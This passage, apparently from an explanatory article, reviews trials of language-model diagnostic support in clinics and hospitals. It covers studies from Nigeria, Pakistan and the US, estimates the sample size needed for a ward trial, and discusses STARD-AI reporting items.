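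The trial could have shown a small benefit at most, because only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Hospital patients are sicker, and a wrong diagnosis harms them more, so a model could help them more.

Good advice also has to change what clinicians do. When the model raised its most serious kind of alert, experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 of them and ignored it in 232.

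A Nigerian study allows a direct comparison between reviewing notes and seeing patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians there examined and treated the same patients, and judged the two versions of each plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients.

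Academic physicians who later read a selected sample of the notes saw signs of better care, mainly in managing long-term risks. The physicians who had examined the patients saw no significant improvement on average, and the plans agreed no better with these physicians' diagnoses. Laboratory tests also did not show that health workers detected more of the tested conditions. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. The two groups of physicians did not judge the same set of patients, so the comparison is inexact, but it is a reason not to rely on notes alone.

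Bassett and colleagues also cite a randomised trial from Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the university LUMS, that tested whether AI tools could help physicians make more accurate diagnoses. This is closer to practice than scoring the model alone, but it still doesn't measure patients' health.

A model alone can perform very differently from a doctor using one. Marx and colleagues cite an American randomised trial on written cases in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did better by itself. They also cite a trial with emergency patients in which a computer program that listed possible diagnoses did not improve diagnostic quality.

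A trial on medical wards could settle the question VALID leaves open, with a model reading each patient's file on the first evening and again before discharge. If 15% of patients suffer a diagnostic error, as in the Swiss hospitals, and the model cut that to 10%, a trial would need about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing all 1,400 files at VALID's $40 per case would cost about $56,000. The trial would actually need more patients than this, because patients who share a doctor are not independent and because reviewers who disagree as often as the Swiss pair did would make the difference harder to detect. Deaths and transfers to intensive care are less open to dispute than a reviewer's verdict, but they are rarer, so a trial that measured them would need many more patients.

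### What STARD-AI asks studies to report

A reporting checklist cannot repair a weak design, but it can let readers see where the weakness is. Besides its own items on datasets, evaluation and bias, STARD-AI builds on the general STARD list, which asks for a diagram of how patients entered and left the study. The general list also asks whether the people who interpreted the test under study could see clinical information and the reference diagnosis, and whether those who set the reference diagnosis could see the test's result. (The AMIE study followed TRIPOD-LLM, a separate checklist for research on language models.)

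Bassett and colleagues do much of this. They registered the study in a South African research database, offer the protocol on request, and report how many cases each model answered and why some answers were missing. They also clearly describe what the specialists saw at each step. They leave out the diagram's counts of excluded records, and they don't score adults and children separately, although different specialists set the reference diagnoses for the two groups.
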